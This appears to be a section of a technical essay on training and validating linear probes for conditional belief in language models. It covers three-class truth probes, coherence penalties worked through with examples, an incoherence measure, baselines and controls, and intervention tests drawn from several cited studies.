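Invented cities are useful because a confident answer about them can only come from the premise. But a probe with two classes has no class for the six undecided cells. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that an output of 0.5 in such cases could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't read what the model represents.

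One study tested probes on true statements, false statements and statements about invented cities, medicines and words, using 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two-class probes often confidently labelled the statements about invented things as true or false, even though they could abstain. The study also introduced a probe with a separate direction for each of the three kinds of statement, which transferred better between topics. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which suggests that a low truth score isn't the same as evidence of falsehood.

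Some countries are monarchies, so even Brovelin has some chance of being in one. "Neither" is therefore better understood as a label for missing evidence than as a degree of belief. When a researcher can calculate the correct probability, it is a better target than "neither".

Dies and colleagues used the same three labels for "Given x, P". If x is true or "neither", the sentence gets the label of P. If x is false, the sentence is labeled "neither", whatever P is. They divided 6,750 training sentences among the nine combinations of labels for x and P. This scheme suits their study, which covers only premises the model doesn't reject. It would not be enough to teach a probe conditional belief, because the label depends only on the separate truth values of x and P. A probe could predict it without using any information about how x bears on P. A false premise also never changes a false claim's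 label to "true". In the Paris example, both hypotheses would be labeled "neither" after the handover, although granting the premise gives a clear answer.

In an earlier paper, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) labelled "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" as "neither", even though it is true in the cartoon, because they were interested in the real world. A probe for belief conditional on the story would need the label "true" instead.

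The 2025 paper also shows that undecided statements in a prompt can change which other statements a model endorses. When the prompt began with 100 statements about invented cities, the median model stopped endorsing about half of the true statements about real cities that it had endorsed before. Statements about fictional cities had about half that effect. The researchers also retrained a probe with the invented or fictional statements relabelled as true, which changed its classification of fewer than 2% of the true city statements. The two results are not directly comparable because relabelling changes the probe's training but not the model's context, so the smaller figure is not evidence that the model's internal representations are stable across contexts.

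### The loss, term by term

A three-class probe gives each statement probabilities t, f and n for "true", "false" and "neither". The laws of probability can apply to p = t/(t + f), the probability that the statement is true given that it is either true or false. For statements labelled "neither", t and f are both small and their ratio means little, so these statements should count towards the supervised error but not towards any penalty for breaking the laws of probability.

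Let p(H) be the output for the hypothesis alone, p(H; Q) the output after an affirmed premise, p(H; not Q) the output after a denied one, and p(H; R) the output after an irrelevant one. The loss has five terms:

| Term | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Supervised error | −ln(probability given to the correct label) |
| Complements | [p(H) + p(not H) − 1]², and the same in every other context |
| Total probability | [p(H) − p(Q)·p(H; Q) − (1 − p(Q))·p(H; not Q)]² |
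| Product rule | [p(Q and H) − p(Q)·p(H; Q)]² |
| Irrelevance | [p(H; R) − p(H)]² |

The researcher multiplies each of the last four terms by a chosen weight and adds the results to the supervised error. CCS already uses the complements term as its consistency loss. The other three extend the same idea to pairs of statements.

In the mountain village example, Q is that the village is at high altitude and H is that it snows there every winter. A probe might output 0.9 for Q, 0.75 for H, and 0.8 for H after Q is affirmed. If it outputs 0.3 for H after Q is denied, the total is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, which equals its output for H, so there is no penalty. If it outputs 0.7 instead, the total is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.79 and the penalty is (0.79 − 0.75)² = 0.0016.

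This penalty is very small for an output that is wrong by 0.4, because the term multiplies that error by the probability that Q is false, which is only 0.1, before squaring. If Q had a probability of 0.5, the same error would give a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04, which is 25 times as large. Premises to which the model assigns a probability near 0.5 are therefore the most useful for this term.

The total probability and product terms also assume that the probe should grant the premise, so they would penalise a rational default belief. For example, someone reading the guidebook that is right 80% of the time should give snow a probability of about 0.786 after a high listing and 0.646 after a low one. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.77 instead of 0.75, although the reader has made no mistake. The correct weights are the probabilities of the two listings, 0.74 and 0.26.

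### Why coherence alone cannot train the probe

A probe that ignores the premise and always outputs 0.75 for H satisfies the total-probability term perfectly, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.75. It also satisfies the irrelevance term. The table compares it with a probe that tracks conditional belief:

| Probe | Complements | Total probability | Product rule | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
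| Outputs 0.8 and 0.3 after affirmed and denied premises | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs 0.8 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0 |
| Always outputs 0.75, and 0.72 for "Q and H" | 0 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0 |
| Always outputs 0.75, and 0.675 for "Q and H" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product rule detects the context-blind probe only if the probe's output for "Q and H" is correct. If the probe computes that output as though Q and H were independent, it gets 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and all four penalties fall to zero.

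A more extreme solution is a probe that detects whether each statement would be true in one particular novel, regardless of the prompt. It would have no penalty on any of the four terms because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, "true at world w" obeys the laws of probability for any possible world w.

The supervised error rules these solutions out. If a context-blind probe assigns "Paris is in a republic" a probability of 0.95 after the handover, it assigns the correct label at most 0.05, so its loss is at least −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. In the other rows, the same output gives a loss of only about 0.05. The labels in the affirmed row are therefore essential, and the coherence terms can at most refine what the probe learns from them.

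They may also refine it in the wrong direction, because the model's own beliefs may be incoherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that Paleka and colleagues checked models' forecasts for consistency across negations, conjunctions and conditional probabilities, and found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length. A probe trained with heavy coherence penalties could make such a model look more coherent than it is. The irrelevance term carries the same risk, given how much statements about invented cities changed models' answers. Training one probe with the four terms and one without would be a sensible check. If only the penalised probe looks coherent on new items, the coherence probably comes from the probe's training.

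### Measuring the coherence of a whole set

The penalties above check a few equations at a time. Rowan Hess and Lionel Levine proposed a measure for any number of related statements in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*. They call a set of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. The incoherence of a probe's outputs q is their distance from the nearest coherent set p:

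incoherence(q) = the minimum, over all coherent p, of Σ d(pᵢ, qᵢ)

where d measures the difference between two probabilities, for example by squaring it.

Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for Q, 0.75 for H and 0.8 for "Q and H". These probabilities are incoherent, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. If we measure distance as the sum of squared differences, the nearest coherent set leaves Q at 0.9 and moves the other two to 0.775. The incoherence is the distance to that set, 0.025² + 0.025² = 0.00125.

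The complements term is the special case of the measure for a single statement and its negation, with d equal to twice the squared difference, which gives (p(H) + p(not H) − 1)². Hess and Levine also consider versions of d based on KL divergence, which penalise the same discrepancy more heavily near 0 and 1. For example, outputs of 0.55 and 0.55 for a statement and its negation add up to 1.1, as do outputs of 0.98 and 0.12, but by their approximation the first pair has an incoherence of about 0.01 and the second about 0.04.

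An earlier theorem by Predd and colleagues, similar to Joyce's, helps in choosing d. For any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, there is a matching d for which the nearest coherent set always scores better than the incoherent original.

Hess and Levine suggest applying the measure to probes at several layers, to rephrasings of a statement and to many related statements at once. They suspect that a model's beliefs come from a set of heuristics that sometimes conflict, and that different probes may detect different ones. They also propose a term that rewards decisive outputs, because a probe could otherwise be coherent but useless. For example, a probe that assigns 0.5 to Q, to H and to "Q and H" is coherent, because Q and H might always be true together. A probe trained with labels doesn't need this reward, and a probe meant to report degrees of belief works better without it.

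The measure covers statements and their combinations, but extending it to conditional probabilities is not straightforward. The proof that there is only one nearest coherent set relies on the average of two coherent sets also being coherent, which can fail with conditional probabilities. For example, if each set lists P(Q), P(H|Q), P(H|not Q) and P(H) in that order, then (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both obey the law of total probability, but their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1), does not.

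One way around this is to probe Q, H and "Q and H", correct the three outputs with the measure, and then divide to obtain P(H|Q). Dies and colleagues tried a similar second method, training a probe on sentences of the form "x and P" to estimate the probabilities of all nine combinations of labels, then calculating the conditional probability from them. In every model and topic, this method's stability scores correlated positively with those of the direct method, but they were compressed towards 1. The outputs also changed when the researchers swapped x and P, although the order doesn't affect whether the whole sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard requires a measurement to stay consistent under such rewording.

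### Baselines and controls

A hypothesis-only baseline receives the hypothesis without its context. With the weights suggested for the Paris item, its accuracy should be 50%. If its accuracy approaches the full probe's, the labels can be predicted from the wording of the hypotheses, as is partly true in SNLI. A premise-only baseline can detect the same problem in the premises.

An ordinary truth probe is the other natural baseline, and it may be hard to beat. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on exam questions generally ranked held-out exam answers less well than probes trained on simple factual statements did. If an ordinary truth probe does as well as the new one after affirmed premises that contradict the facts, the special training has not helped. Both probes should be trained on the same number of examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* left this control to future work when it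 compared probes trained on one kind of user with probes trained on both.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a further control, which is to shuffle the correct belief states among the training examples, refit the probe with the same settings and test it on unshuffled examples. The refitted probe should fail. If it succeeds, the test is flawed, perhaps because the correct answers hardly vary. But shuffling breaks shortcuts as well as real relationships, so the original probe may still rely on a shortcut even if the refitted one fails.

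A control task trains the probe on labels that follow an arbitrary rule. For example, a researcher could randomly choose which of the eight combinations of premise and hypothesis in the Paris item to label "true", then apply that rule to every city. If the probe learns arbitrary rules as easily as the real one, its success shows only that the activations encode which kind of prompt the model was given.

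Keeping the probe linear makes this less likely. If the model stored the type of premise and the usual answer as separate directions and never combined them, a linear probe could get at most seven of the eight combinations right, because it can't match the usual answer in three rows and reverse it in the fourth, the affirmed row. With triple weight on the affirmed row, its best score would be 75%. A higher score on new cities would suggest that the model had already combined the premise with the usual answer.

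### New identities and new kinds of context

A probe may do well on the cities it was trained on because it has memorised them. Dies and colleagues used 55% of their statements for training, 20% for calibration and 25% for testing, and kept each city, medicine or word in only one of these groups. In the Paris design, each country also needs to stay in one group, or the probe could learn that any mention of Belgium makes "monarchy" true. A large drop in accuracy on new countries would suggest memorisation.

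Researchers should also hold out whole topics and framings. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) selected layers by how well probes performed on their training data, then checked the choice by training on three of four topics and testing on the fourth. Researchers could do the same with framings, for example by training on reports and suppositions and testing on novels. A probe that fails only on the held-out framing has learned something specific to the framings used in training. Researchers could use the error scores of Schouten and colleagues to tell whether the failure comes from irrelevant text or from denied premises.

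Comparing AUROC with accuracy helps identify why a probe fails in a new context. If AUROC stays high while accuracy falls, the context has shifted all the probe's outputs, but its direction still separates the classes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports this kind of shift when statements move from plain text into a chat template. If AUROC also falls, refitting the probe in the new context can show whether the activations still encode the information.

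The coherence terms compare probabilities across contexts, so even a harmless shift affects them. If adding any premise raised every output by 0.1, the total probability would rise by 0.1 and the probe would seem incoherent. Each framing therefore needs its own calibration before anyone interprets the penalties.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can pass all these tests with a direction that plays no part in the model's computation. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how ordinary linear regression can lead to this. Along each main axis of variation in the activations, the weight a regression probe assigns is

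weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Two invented axes show the effect:

| Axis | Covariance | Variance | Weight with λ/n = 0 | Weight with λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Nearly constant | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.01 |

Without regularisation, the nearly constant axis dominates the probe even though it is barely related to the target.

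Emneby and colleagues tested this on one of the small transformers that Shai and colleagues had trained to predict artificial processes. An unregularised probe predicted the belief states with about one fortieth of the error of a regularised one. But when the researchers used the unregularised probe to change the belief, the model's predictions hardly changed, whereas the regularised probe changed them almost as intended. Testing the probes on held-out sequences would not have revealed the problem, because the unregularised probe was still about ten times as accurate there. So although Shai and colleagues showed that the belief state can be read from the model, the direction that predicts it best is not necessarily the one the model uses.

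In Llama-2-7B, the researchers swapped the probed value between people born in different decades and measured how far the model's answer was from the birth decade of the person whose value was swapped in. The squared error was 13.7 with the unregularised probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with the regularised one. They recommend choosing λ by the effect of interventions instead of by accuracy. Their theory covers regression on continuous quantities, which fits probes for computed posteriors. They did not test logistic regression, which many truth probes use.

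Interventions need their own controls, because shifting a model's activations could make any word more or less likely. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activation just before the last part of a statement, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", once towards truth and once away from it. They compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on random text of the same length. If the difference between the two shifts were 0.8 for "Latvia" and 0.5 for the random text, only 0.3 would count as specific to truth. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for their probe and 0.16 for a mass-mean probe. A probe based on the work of Bürger and colleagues reached 0.41 but transferred poorly to other topics, so a direction can influence a model without being a general signal for truth.

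Testing a probe for conditional beliefs requires a more specific intervention. After "Suppose that France has handed Paris over to Belgium", researchers could push the activation for "Paris is in a monarchy" towards falsehood along the probe's direction. They could then ask one question that depends on the supposition, such as whether the city's mayor might now serve under a king, and another that tells the model to set the supposition aside and say how Paris is really governed. If the direction represents conditional belief, only the first answer should change. If both change, the direction probably also represents the model's beliefs about the real world. If neither changes, the probe may still be useful for monitoring, but it has not found a belief that the model uses when it reasons from the premise.
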